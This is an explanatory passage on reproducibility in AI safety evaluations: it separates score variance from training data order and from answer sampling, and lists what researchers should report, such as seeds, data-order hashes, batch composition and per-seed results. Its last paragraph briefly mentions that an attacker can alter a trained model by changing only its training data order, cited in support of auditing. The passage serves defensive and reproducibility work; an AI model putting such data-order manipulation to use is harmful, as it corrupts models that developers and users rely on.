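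Sampling more answers from one model reduces sampling noise but not the noise from data order, so it can't replace training several models with different shuffle seeds. With standard deviations of 2.1 points from data order and 2.0 from sampling, a score based on one set of answers has a total standard deviation of 2.9. Averaging ten sets from the same model lowers it to 2.2, and no number of sets can bring it below 2.1.

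Anyone who wants to judge or repeat a safety result would need the following information:

- The seeds and what each one controlled. A single number labelled "seed" doesn't reveal whether order, initialisation and sampling changed together.
- The order itself, as a list of example identifiers or a hash (a short code calculated from that list). Chang and colleagues used hashes to check that their repeated pre-training runs followed the original order.
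- The composition of the batches, including the batch size and any examples that the software dropped or shortened. In the same study, limiting SFT examples to 2,048 tokens removed 1.42% of them, compared with 0.50% at 4,096 tokens.
- The spread across training runs, with the result for each seed. Researchers should report this separately from the spread across repeated tests of one model.
- The temperature and the judge used in testing.

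Some researchers already publish much of this. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of DPO with newly generated answers, reports means and variances across seeds, lists the seeds and provides its configuration files. Recording the data order would also help auditors detect tampering, since Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker can alter a trained model by changing only that order.
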